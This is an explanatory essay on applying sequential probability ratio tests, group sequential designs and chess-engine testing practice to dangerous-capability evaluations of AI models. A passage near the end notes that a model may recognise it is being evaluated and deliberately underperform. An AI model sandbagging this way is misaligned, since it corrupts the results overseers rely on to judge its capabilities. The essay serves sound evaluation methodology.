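The developers had run both tests with a very long thinking time because they had tuned the parameters for long games. In short games, they measured the patch as 1.5 Elo weaker than the current version, give or take 1.5. So the patch probably helps in long games and hurts in short ones, and both passes are valid only for long games. Similarly, a result from testing a model with 10 million tokens per attempt may not hold for an attacker who can use 100 million.

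### What pairing saves

If the developers had ignored the pairs and treated the 78,172 games as independent, they would have calculated a variance per game of 0.1282 from the wins, draws and losses. That is 2.85 times the 0.0450 calculated from the pairs.

The difference comes from correlation between the two games in each pair. If two results have the same variance and correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + r) times what it would be if they were independent. Here 1 + r is 0.0450/0.1282, or 0.35, so r is about −0.65. When the patched version wins one game in a pair, it tends to do worse in the other.

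Only 14 of the patched version's 20,207 wins came in pairs where it won both games, and another 7,174 came in pairs with a draw. The remaining 13,019 wins must each have been paired with a loss. Each version therefore won once in a third of all pairs, most likely because the opening favored White or Black so heavily that whichever version had the better side won. These pairs contain 26,038 of the 40,101 decisive games, which look like a great deal of random variation when counted singly but are ties when counted as pairs.

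Fishtest's documentation also describes how to use the gap between the two variances to estimate how lopsided the openings are. For the May games, the estimate is that the favored side scores about 79% of the points from a typical opening, an advantage of roughly 230 Elo. The openings Fishtest used in 2019 were much less lopsided. Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, estimated their variation at about 70 Elo, close to the figure from a larger analysis of some 150 Fishtest runs. In the same discussion, Michel called the correlation within pairs "real and quite strong" but wondered whether the openings explained all of it, since the two engines in a Fishtest match are closely related.

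Overstating the variance by a factor of 2.85 shrinks the LLR by the same factor. With the same score bounds, the May result would have had an LLR of only 1.04, and the test would have needed about 223,000 games to pass at the same rate of progress. *A SPRT implementation using pentanomial frequencies and a simulation tool* simulated milder openings and found a smaller loss. The pentanomial test averaged 1,806 games with a 95% pass rate, while the simpler test averaged 2,186 games with a 97% pass rate, which was higher than the developers had specified.

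Overlooking this kind of negative correlation only makes a test use more games than it needs. AI trials are more likely to be positively correlated, and overlooking that makes a test stop too soon.

### Faulty machines and lucky patches

The pentanomial model assumes that the five probabilities are the same on every volunteer's computer. An overloaded machine might lose games on time, and a misconfigured one might favor one version. Fishtest therefore runs a chi-squared test to compare each machine's results with the average.

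For example, a machine that played 1,000 pairs of the May test should have returned about 176 pairs worth half a point, 640 worth one point and 184 worth one and a half. If it instead returned 230, 600 and 170, squaring each count's difference from the expected number and dividing by the expected number would give 16.6, 2.5 and 1.1, which add up to about 20. Chance alone would produce a sum that large about once in 24,000 times. Fishtest displays such a deviation in yellow or red. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* treats an occasional one as no great worry and a machine that produces them regularly as a possible cause for concern.

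The check works because one machine can play hundreds of games, and their results should resemble those from other machines. Anthropic's chemistry evaluation of Mythos 5.1 had only three grades, too few for any statistical test to tell whether the one expert who disagreed was mistaken. An evaluator who discarded that expert's grade would therefore be choosing the result.

Repeated tries are another source of error. If an idea fails, its author can adjust a number and try again, and each try is another chance to pass by luck. With the first test alone, a worthless idea would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Requiring it to pass a second test as well reduces this to about 0.3%. The developers' rule of thumb is that four or five tries at one idea are enough.

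Even so, the measured gains of patches that pass are too high on average, because lucky results help a patch pass and patches with unlucky results are left out. The Stockfish developers therefore expect the total gain between two versions to be less than the sum of the gains measured for individual patches. They see the same effect with openings, where a patch chosen because it did well from one collection may do worse from another. Similarly, an evaluator who picks the prompt that does best on a set of tasks, and then reports its success rate on those same tasks, tends to overstate how well it works.

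### What an AI evaluator can borrow

The easiest practice for AI developers to copy is fixing the hypotheses in advance. Fishtest has standard bounds, and its developers advise anyone in doubt to use them, so patch authors can't easily choose bounds to suit their own patches. AI developers could publish p_low and p_high for each threat in their safety frameworks before they have a model to test. This would require no statistics beyond what the frameworks already imply, and it would answer Mowshowitz's question about CB-2.

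Automatic stopping is nearly as easy in cybersecurity, where a program scores each attack and could also update the LLR. The person hoping for a particular verdict shouldn't decide when to stop. In studies with human participants, evaluators have to book people weeks ahead, so checking whether to stop after every trial may be impractical, but they can still write down the stopping rule beforehand.

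Stockfish's way of handling bugs is also worth copying. A developer who finds a bug early in a test fixes the patch and submits it as a new test, with the LLR reset to zero. An evaluator who improves her prompts halfway through a test also changes the success rate, p. If she keeps the old LLR, she mixes evidence about two different success rates, and failures with the weaker prompts will count towards concluding that the capability is absent with the stronger ones.

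Pairing can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two models. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better at network attacks than its predecessor. Half of her tasks are easy, with a success rate of about 90% for either model, and half are hard, with a rate of about 10%. If each model gets its own random tasks, each result has a variance of 0.25 and the difference between two results has a variance of 0.50. If both models attempt the same task, the variation in difficulty cancels out and the variance of the difference falls to 0.18, so she needs only 36% as many trials.

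Pairing doesn't help when a threshold is an absolute rate, as it usually is. An evaluator testing whether a model succeeds at least 20% of the time has no second score to subtract. Pairing is also awkward with human participants, because someone who has already planned an attack without the model can't approach the same task fresh with it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Stockfish's tests take little compute. One processor core can play four short games in about two minutes and four long ones in about twelve. A first test of 160,000 short games uses about 1,300 core-hours, and a second test of 160,000 long games uses about 8,000. With 10,000 cores, both could finish in under an hour. By comparison, ten attempts at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens.

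Expensive trials mean small samples, which affects which statistics are safe to use. The formula behind the May result needs an estimate of the variance. The 39,086 pairs give an excellent estimate, but AISI's ten attempts, three of them successful, are too few. With the success rates of 5% and 20% used earlier, the exact LLR for AISI's result is 2.96, while the chess approximation, using the variance estimated from the ten attempts, gives 1.25. After ten straight failures, the estimated variance would be zero and the formula couldn't be computed.

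For trials that either succeed or fail, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using the exact test, because the success rate is the only unknown. But if graders give marks out of ten, the spread of the marks is also unknown, as it is in chess, and a handful of plans is too few to estimate it reliably.

Stockfish developers also test against a stable opponent, since the current version plays at the same strength throughout the test and any computer can run a copy. A human baseline is much less stable. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, the generalists were ahead in June and the specialists were ahead in September, and the change of people may have mattered more than the change of model.

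The largest difference is in the consequences of a wrong decision. Stockfish's developers test so many patches that a 5% error rate describes how often they actually make mistakes. A bad patch that gets in weakens the engine slightly until someone removes it. Rejecting a good patch does even less harm because the current version is still a good engine, so they can treat "not proven" as "no". A company makes only a few decisions a year about whether to release a model. If it releases the model's weights and then learns that the test missed a danger, it can't take them back. Stockfish's success with 5% error rates therefore doesn't justify using them for model releases.

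### Why small differences need so many trials

Chess developers can need 160,000 games for one test because they are looking for very small differences. The Stockfish project estimates that measuring an Elo difference accurately at this level takes tens of thousands of games. These figures don't show that sequential testing is hopeless with a few dozen trials when the differences of interest are larger.

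Let d be the gap between the two hypotheses, measured in standard deviations of a single trial. When the true rate is halfway between them, where the test usually takes longest, the average number of trials for 5% error rates is about

(2.944 / d)².

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two hypotheses, because the expected difference in total score after N trials is proportional to N, while random variation grows only with the square root of N. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of trials needed to distinguish the hypotheses equally well.

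Ajedrecista checked this in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* by simulating 10,000 tests at each of two settings. With bounds of 0 and 6 on an older version of the rating scale, tests averaged 30,720 games when the true gain was midway between the bounds. With bounds of 0 and 3, they averaged 122,159, almost four times as many. The longest run took 933,396 games.

In the May test, the bounds were 0.12 percentage points of score apart and the standard deviation was 21 points, so d was 0.0058 and the formula gives 262,000 games. In the network-attack example, the rates are 15 percentage points apart and the standard deviation is about 31 points, so d is 0.48. That is 83 times as large, so the number of trials falls by a factor of about 6,900, to 38. Wald's more exact calculation gave 36.

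Chess developers also see tests end early when a patch is unusually good. The guide for engine developers *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* describes a patch with an estimated gain of 14 Elo that passed after 4,186 games.

An evaluator would need about as many trials as chess-engine developers do if she wanted to detect differences as small as the ones they test for. Telling a success rate of 20% from one of 21% would take about 14,000 attempts, or up to 1.4 trillion tokens on a task like The Last Ones. Few safety decisions depend on a single percentage point, so she doesn't need to test for a difference that small.

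She can also try to widen the gap. The Stockfish developers compare test designs using the rule that total cost is proportional to the cost of one game divided by the square of the normalized Elo difference. By the same rule, an attempt that costs ten times as much lowers the total cost if it makes d more than about 3.2 times as large. A larger token budget might do that for a network attack, if models with the dangerous capability use the extra tokens to finish and models without it stay stuck. She can check this on older models before spending anything on the new one.

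## How many trials it takes to conclude that a capability is absent

In the network-attack example, the SPRT takes 18 straight failures to clear a model that never succeeds, which could use 1.8 billion tokens on a task like The Last Ones. A rule built for that case could clear the model after 14 failures. No rule that keeps the missed-danger rate at 5% can always clear it after 13.

### The shortest possible run of failures

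Suppose an evaluator declares a capability absent after n straight failures. A model whose success rate is exactly p_high will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p_high)^n. When it does, its results look just like those of a model that can't do the task at all, so she wrongly clears it. Her missed-danger rate is therefore at least (1 − p_high)^n, whatever she does after other results. To keep that at or below beta, she needs

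n ≥ ln(beta) / ln(1 − p_high).

| p_high | Straight failures needed, 5% missed danger | Straight failures needed, 1% missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Tightening the missed-danger rate from 5% to 1% takes only about half as many trials again, while halving p_high roughly doubles the number.

Randomizing part of the decision doesn't get around the limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning systems that have to avoid unsafe actions, includes a short proof that covers randomized rules. Applied here, if a model fails every trial, the probability that a rule clears it within n trials is at most beta / (1 − p_high)^n, where beta is the allowance for missed dangers. With beta at 5% and p_high at 20%, that is 15% after five trials. An evaluator could clear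 a random 15% of such models that early, but she would use up her whole allowance and could never clear the rest.

The run of failures also has to start with the first trial. If the evaluator restarts her count after each success, a dangerous model has more chances to produce a long run of failures by chance. A model with a 20% success rate has a 33% chance of failing 14 times in a row at some point in 50 trials, and it would be certain to do so eventually if she kept testing indefinitely.

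No run of failures, however long, shows that p is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) derives the same minimum run and argues that finite data can justify only a claim that p is below some small number. By contrast, a single success is enough to show that a model violates a standard of never succeeding. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) builds a method for finding unsafe machines around this asymmetry. Its version of the SPRT has only one boundary, for declaring a machine unsafe. This test detects every unsafe machine after a finite average number of trials, but a machine that performs well can be tested indefinitely.

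### What a run of failures rules out

The same formula gives an upper confidence bound on the success rate. After n failures and no successes, the evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails n independent trials in a row, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate were higher, n straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 3% after 100 failures, compared with an exact bound of 2.95%, and 30% after ten failures, compared with 25.9%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30.

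Drug companies use the rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for setting an upper limit on the risk.

Evaluators could report the same bound. None of the ten plans that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview met Anthropic's standard for notable capability. If similar participants each had the same independent chance of producing such a plan, that chance could still be as high as 26%. Reporting "at most 26%" rather than "none of ten" makes it much easier to see how little ten trials can exclude, and lets readers who disagree with an evaluator's choice of p_high compare the result with their own.

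### Choosing p_high from the attacker's attempts

An attacker who succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) in 50. An evaluator should therefore start with the chance of success over the attacker's whole campaign and work back to a rate per attempt.

Let B be the number of attempts an attacker can make, and let c be the highest acceptable chance that at least one succeeds. Then p_high is the rate at which a campaign of B attempts succeeds with probability exactly c:

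(1 − p_high)^B = 1 − c.

Substituting this into the formula for the minimum run gives

n ≥ B × ln(beta) / ln(1 − c).

The required number of trials is therefore proportional to the number of attempts the attacker can make. The figures in the table are for 50 attempts and a 5% missed-danger rate.

| Acceptable chance that the campaign succeeds | p_high | Straight failures needed | Trials per attacker attempt |
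|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 217 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0.21% | 1,422 | 28 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 14,904 | 298 |

If an evaluator makes only as many attempts as the attacker and they all fail, she can rule out only campaigns with a better than 95% chance of success. To rule out campaigns with a 50% chance, she has to make several times as many attempts as the attacker.

This makes it infeasible to conclude that a capability is absent when anyone can easily repeat the attack. Reaching that conclusion is more feasible when something limits the attacker, such as scarce materials or defenders who will notice a failed attempt. If an attacker could try only three times and a 20% chance of at least one success were acceptable, p_high would be 7.2% and 41 straight failures would be enough.

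The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than this assumption implies. If the model lacks some essential skill, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and the campaign will do worse than predicted.

### Tasks with several stages

Many attacks have stages, and an evaluator can test each stage separately instead of running complete attempts. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up infrastructure or acquiring resources. On one four-stage task, they started each model ten times from a prepared position at the beginning of each stage. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 times.

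*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies about a campaign. The goal was to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If all four stages have the same success rate, 40 failures are consistent with a rate of up to 8.8% per stage, since 0.912^40 is 2.5%. If any failure also sends the attacker back to the beginning, completing the task takes four successes in a row, which at 8.8% each happens about once in 16,600 tries. Under these assumptions, the record meets the 1% target for campaigns of up to 185 stage attempts.

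If the attacker instead keeps all progress after a failure, the same record meets the target for only ten stage attempts. An intruder who steals a password usually still has it when the next step fails, so ten is probably the more accurate figure for network attacks. The difference between the two assumptions is much larger for long campaigns. For a four-stage task and a million stage attempts, bounding the chance of completion at one in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed trials if every failure erases all progress and about 16 million if none does.

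Testing by stages takes few trials because it multiplies small probabilities together, but the calculation requires that the model never does better at a stage during a real attack than it does from the prepared position, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that stage tests can't check this, and they cite earlier work in which stage-based estimates understated how often models completed whole tasks.

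### Allowing for a few successes

Fourteen trials are enough to clear a model that never succeeds, but many acceptable models will succeed occasionally. A model with a success rate of 5% (p_low) has only a 49% chance of failing 14 times in a row, so requiring 14 consecutive failures would leave about half of such models uncleared.

The evaluator can fix this by tolerating some successes, which takes more trials. Every plan in the table uses a fixed number of trials and has a missed-danger rate of at most 5% when p_high is 20%.

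| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of not clearing a model at 1% | Chance of not clearing a model at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 13% | 51% |
| 1 | 22 | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 37 | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 4 | 44 | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 5 | 50 | under 0.1% | 4% |

The last row is the 50-trial design from earlier. It uses 36 more trials than the first row, all to reduce false alarms on acceptable models. If the evaluator sets p_low at 1% instead of 5%, 22 trials keep both error rates below 5%.

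Sequential testing can save trials without beating the lower limit on how many are needed to conclude that a capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. They report that a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The public abstract doesn't give the success rates behind this figure, but the saving in the network-attack example is close to it. At a true success rate of 5%, the SPRT averages 31 trials instead of 50, or 38% fewer.

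Stopping early can save trials because a fixed design includes extra ones in case some attempts succeed. If the first 18 of 50 attempts all fail, the evaluator no longer needs the other 32. A plan that tolerates no successes includes no extra trials, so stopping early can't save any when every attempt fails.

The SPRT takes 18 straight failures instead of 14 because it can also conclude that the capability is absent after longer runs that include at least one success, and those runs add to the missed-danger rate. A model with a 20% success rate fails 18 times in a row with probability 1.8%, and the longer runs account for the rest of the test's 4.5% missed-danger rate. With p_low at 1%, 14 straight failures are enough to reach Wald's lower boundary.

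A more general limit covers models that sometimes succeed. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves one for deciding from logged data whether a new policy improves on an old one, and the argument carries over to success rates. If the true rate is p, each trial contributes on average this much evidence against p_high:

D = p × ln(p / p_high) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p_high))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. Any rule that always ends by declaring absence at this true rate, and wrongly declares it at p_high with probability at most beta, needs an average of at least ln(1/beta) / D trials. With p_high at 20% and beta at 5%, the minimum averages are:

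| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.4 |
| 1% | 16.6 |
| 2% | 19.6 |
| 5% | 31.9 |
| 10% | 81.7 |

At 5%, the minimum is slightly higher than the 28.2 trials that Coad's limit gives for an SPRT-style test. Such a test may end with a false alarm 5% of the time, whereas the rules in this table must always clear the model eventually. In both cases the SPRT is close to the minimum at p_low, so a better stopping rule can't save many trials. To use far fewer, an evaluator has to make each trial more informative.

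### Published results that could not have shown absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations, but any plan shorter than the minimum run has this problem. For example, ten attempts can't show at the 5% level that a success rate is below 20%, because a model with a 20% success rate would still fail all ten 10.7% of the time.

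Kaur did a similar audit of eight public safety benchmarks, which are collections of prompts, most of them designed to elicit a harmful answer from a model. Each prompt is one trial, and a harmful output counts as a success. Prompts are cheap, and each benchmark contains between 250 and 2,100 of them. Kaur assumed a range of harm rates and calculated what benchmarks of these sizes could detect.

If the true harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to hold the missed-danger rate to 5%, and seven of the eight benchmarks are larger than that. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, 2,995 prompts are needed, and none of the benchmarks has that many. At that rate, a model would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

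Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more data. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. The eight benchmarks have between 15% and 59% power to detect that fall.

The audit is about the benchmarks' sample sizes, not their quality. Kaur acknowledges that the eight don't all measure the same thing, since one tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The arithmetic still holds for any benchmark of the same size with independent prompts, but it gives overly optimistic results if many prompts are variations on a few templates.

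### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur measures evidence in bits to compare results of different kinds. One bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis over another, and two bits quadruple them. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is the LLR in different units.

Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate. When the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no harmful output in 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, which multiplies its odds by nearly 14. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result provides only 0.375 bits and multiplies the odds by 1.3, because a sample of 520 would usually contain no harmful output at either rate.

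A single harmful output carries 0.625 bits at the lower pair of rates, more than the clean result does. As the rates fall further, the value of the harmful output approaches one bit and that of the clean result approaches zero.

Kaur points out that the order reverses for more common harms. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, but both results favor the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur notes that a single harmful output starts to favor the lower rate when the harm rate being tested exceeds about 0.27%. The comparison therefore shows that zero harmful outputs are more reassuring than one when both results are reassuring, not that a clean benchmark can outweigh a demonstrated danger of this kind.

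### Trials that separate capable models from incapable ones

A failed trial is evidence of absence only to the extent that a capable model would have succeeded. Let q₁ be the probability that a trial succeeds if the model has the capability, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the model doesn't. Each failure then carries

log₂((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)) bits.

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, a failure is nine times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, so it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the capability is absent. With q₁ at 0.1% and q₀ at 0.05%, a failure provides only about 0.0007 bits, and it would take roughly 4,400 failures to provide as much evidence as one failure in the first case. In the network-attack example, a failure provides 0.25 bits, so it would take about 13.

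If evaluators could design trials that good, they would need very few. Two failures would limit the missed-danger rate to 0.1², or 1%.

Failures can be weak evidence that a capability is absent even when a procedure has a high success rate on capable models. If it succeeds 90% of the time on capable models and 85% of the time on incapable ones, each failure provides only 0.58 bits of evidence for absence. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides none. Kaur therefore argues that the attack success rate, which red teams usually report, doesn't show how informative their results are.

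Grouping attempts into larger trials also doesn't reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs. If she groups ten network attacks into one trial, which succeeds if any of the ten does, a model at p_high succeeds in 89% of trials and a model at p_low in 40%. But a failed trial provides exactly ten times the 0.25 bits of evidence that one failed attack provides. To get more evidence from each failed attack, she needs a better procedure, such as better tools or a skilled red team that adapts to the model's answers. Adaptation makes trials harder to count, because a hundred messages from an expert, each building on the last, make up a single trial.

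### Why a failed trial needs a positive control

A failure carries 3.17 bits only if capable models succeed in 90% of trials. If they succeed in only 30%, a failure carries 0.36 bits, and concluding that the capability is absent after two failures misses a capable model 49% of the time instead of 1%. The evaluator can't learn this success rate, q₁, from the model she is testing, because she doesn't know whether it has the capability. She has to estimate it by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability.

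In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no side effects. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, lists appropriate controls and baselines among the things that make a capability assessment valid. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their evaluations succeed on them.

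The control needs enough trials of its own. Chang shows that the rule for runs of failures also works for runs of successes, so it takes 29 successes in a row to establish with 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 90%. Ten successes in ten trials establish only that it is at least 74%. If q₁ were 74%, the missed-danger rate would be 6.7% after two failures by the new model and 1.7% after three.

For The Last Ones, the later version of Mythos Preview could serve as a control. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 30%. Nine straight failures by another model would then be enough to conclude that it is less capable than the control. The evaluator can reuse the control trials for every later model as long as the task, tools and token budget stay the same.

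A control model that is far more capable than the threshold requires will succeed too easily and make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. An evaluator who wants to detect models just above the threshold therefore needs a control that is also just above it. If no model has the capability yet, there is no true control. The evaluator could give an existing model part of the solution and see whether it finishes the task. Success would show that the tools and scoring work, but not how often a capable model would succeed without the help.

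The new model may also behave differently from the control. If it recognizes that it is under evaluation and deliberately underperforms, its q₁ is lower than the control's, and its failures are weaker evidence that the capability is absent than the formula indicates. According to UK AISI, the argument that a model is too incapable to be dangerous is good for models with low enough capabilities, but confidence in it should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, a small improvement in elicitation could change the verdict.

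### Testing several capabilities at once

Developers rarely test for only one capability. Suppose an evaluator tests for ten and will accept the model only if she concludes that all ten are absent. She doesn't need a stricter standard for each test than she would use for a single capability. If one of the capabilities really is dangerous, she can wrongly accept the model only if the test for that capability misses it, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other nine tests can't raise that probability.

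The same logic applies in medicine when a drug must work on several outcomes to win approval. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains that each outcome can be tested at the full significance level.

The drawback is a greater risk of rejecting something acceptable. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the example of a drug tested on two independent outcomes. If the drug has an 80% chance of passing on each, it has a 64% chance of passing on both. Similarly, if an evaluator runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and every capability is at p_low, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Capabilities at which the model never succeeds can't add to this risk, because a false alarm requires successes.

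An evaluator running ten tests can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by allowing each test 0.5%. In an SPRT, this mostly affects the upper boundary, which rises from 2.94 to 5.25. By Wald's approximation, the average number of trials rises from 28 to 31 at a true rate of 5%, and from 19 to 35 at a true rate of 20%. The correction therefore adds few trials when the capabilities are absent, and its main drawback is that real dangers take longer to confirm.

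A developer needs more trials per capability if a regulator may rely on any one of its findings of absence. If the developer tests ten capabilities that are all really at p_high, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding of absence rises to 40%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the Bonferroni method as the usual remedy for trials in which success on any one outcome is enough. The method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With p_high at 20%, each of the ten findings would then need at least 24 straight failures instead of 14.

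Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a Bonferroni correction and a Simes correction for testing several capabilities. The Simes method sorts the tests from strongest to weakest evidence and applies a more lenient standard to each test than to the one before it. By itself, passing a Simes test supports only the claim that at least one of the capabilities is absent, which is too weak to justify a release.

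The exemption from correction also applies only if the model must pass every test to be cleared. If an evaluator runs two independent tests of the same capability, say with different prompts, and clears the model when either one finds the capability absent, the missed-danger rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. To keep it at 5%, she must either clear the model only when both tests find the capability absent or split the 5% between them before she starts.

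## Planned interim checks and stopping when an estimate is precise

The SPRT can stop after any trial, but in a study with human participants, results arrive in groups, weeks apart, so the evaluator gets only a few chances to stop. The SPRT also has no maximum length, which makes it hard to budget for.

Clinical researchers handle both problems with group sequential designs. They set a maximum sample size and plan a few checks of the accumulated results, called looks. At each look they require stronger evidence than a single final test would need, which offsets the increase in false positives that repeated looks would otherwise cause.

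### Boundaries for five looks

The table gives the p-value needed to stop at each of five equally spaced looks when the overall false-positive rate is 5%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

| Share of the sample collected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
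| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same p-value threshold at every check. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but a study that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed, even though that result would be significant in an ordinary test. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design makes stopping almost impossible at first and keeps the last threshold close to 0.05. With two checks, its thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.048, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026).

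For 90% power, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 21% larger than a fixed-size study, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs one less than 3% larger. If the effect is as large as planned, Pocock's design uses a little over two-thirds of the fixed sample on average, and O'Brien and Fleming's uses about three-quarters. If there is no effect, both designs nearly always reach their maximum sample.

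Real cohorts are rarely equal in size or on time. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed schedule with an error-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the researchers may have used by the time they have collected a fraction t of the data. One function that behaves much like Pocock's design is

error spent = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t).

A Pocock-type spending function limits the cumulative chance of a false positive to 1.5% by the first of five equally spaced looks, 2.6% by the second and 5% by the last. If a cohort runs late and the second look comes at 35% of the data instead of 40%, the limit at that look falls to 2.4%, so the researchers use a slightly stricter threshold. They can move a look in this way as long as the results so far don't influence when it happens.

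### Five batches of ten attacks

These thresholds rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for a few dozen successes and failures. For the network attack, with p_low at 5% and p_high at 20%, an evaluator can instead compute the error rates of a five-look plan exactly. This one works:

| Trials completed | "Dangerous" if successes reach | "Absent" if successes are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | – |
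| 20 | 4 | – |
| 30 | 6 | 1 |
| 40 | 6 | 2 |
| 50 | 6 | 5 |

This plan has a false-alarm rate of 4.96% at p_low and a missed-danger rate of 4.87% at p_high. The missed-danger rate was 7.7% for the careless plan described earlier, which used weaker evidence to clear the model early.

The plan averages 37 trials when the true success rate is 5% and 25 when it is 20%. The SPRT averages 31 and 23, but it can run past 50 trials, which is this plan's maximum. The evaluator can run each batch of ten attacks in parallel, so she waits for at most five rounds. The plan's main disadvantage is that it takes 30 trials to clear a model that never succeeds, compared with 18 for the SPRT.

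### Stopping for futility

Clinical researchers also stop studies that are unlikely to succeed. They calculate conditional power, the chance that a study will end with a significant result given the data so far, and stop the study for futility if that chance is too low.

Suppose a study has 90% power with a one-sided 5% test and shows no difference between its two groups at the halfway point. Its conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far, is about 40% if the second half shows the planned effect and about 1% if there is no effect. The decision to stop therefore depends on which effect the researchers assume for the remaining participants.

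Stopping a drug trial for futility is cautious, because a drug that hasn't shown a benefit doesn't get approved. Stopping an uplift study for futility can be risky, because a developer may read "no significant uplift" as permission to release the model, even though the study ended too early to rule uplift out. For example, if 30% of participants in each group had succeeded halfway through a 150-person study, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −21 to +21 percentage points.

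Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance how much uplift would matter and claim safety only if the data rule out an uplift that large. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend at least 95% power, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Researchers who stop an uplift study for futility without passing an equivalence test should report the result as inconclusive.

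### What interim looks could do for uplift studies

The 153-person laboratory study that Musheno cites shows why interim looks may save few participants in an uplift study.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions for laboratory tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe substitutes. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

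Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The paper describes one final analysis of this endpoint and mentions no interim analyses. Interim analyses would have saved few participants anyway, since everyone started in a single batch. Splitting the study into five cohorts starting two weeks apart wouldn't help either, because the fifth cohort would begin just as the first finished. To save participants, the researchers would have to wait for each cohort's results before starting the next, and the study would take up to 40 weeks instead of eight.

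That delay would be a serious problem. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researchers took part in the study, reports that four frontier models came out while it was running. The study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but METR says most of the cost was fixed, so enrolling fewer people would have saved much less than $12,400 per person.

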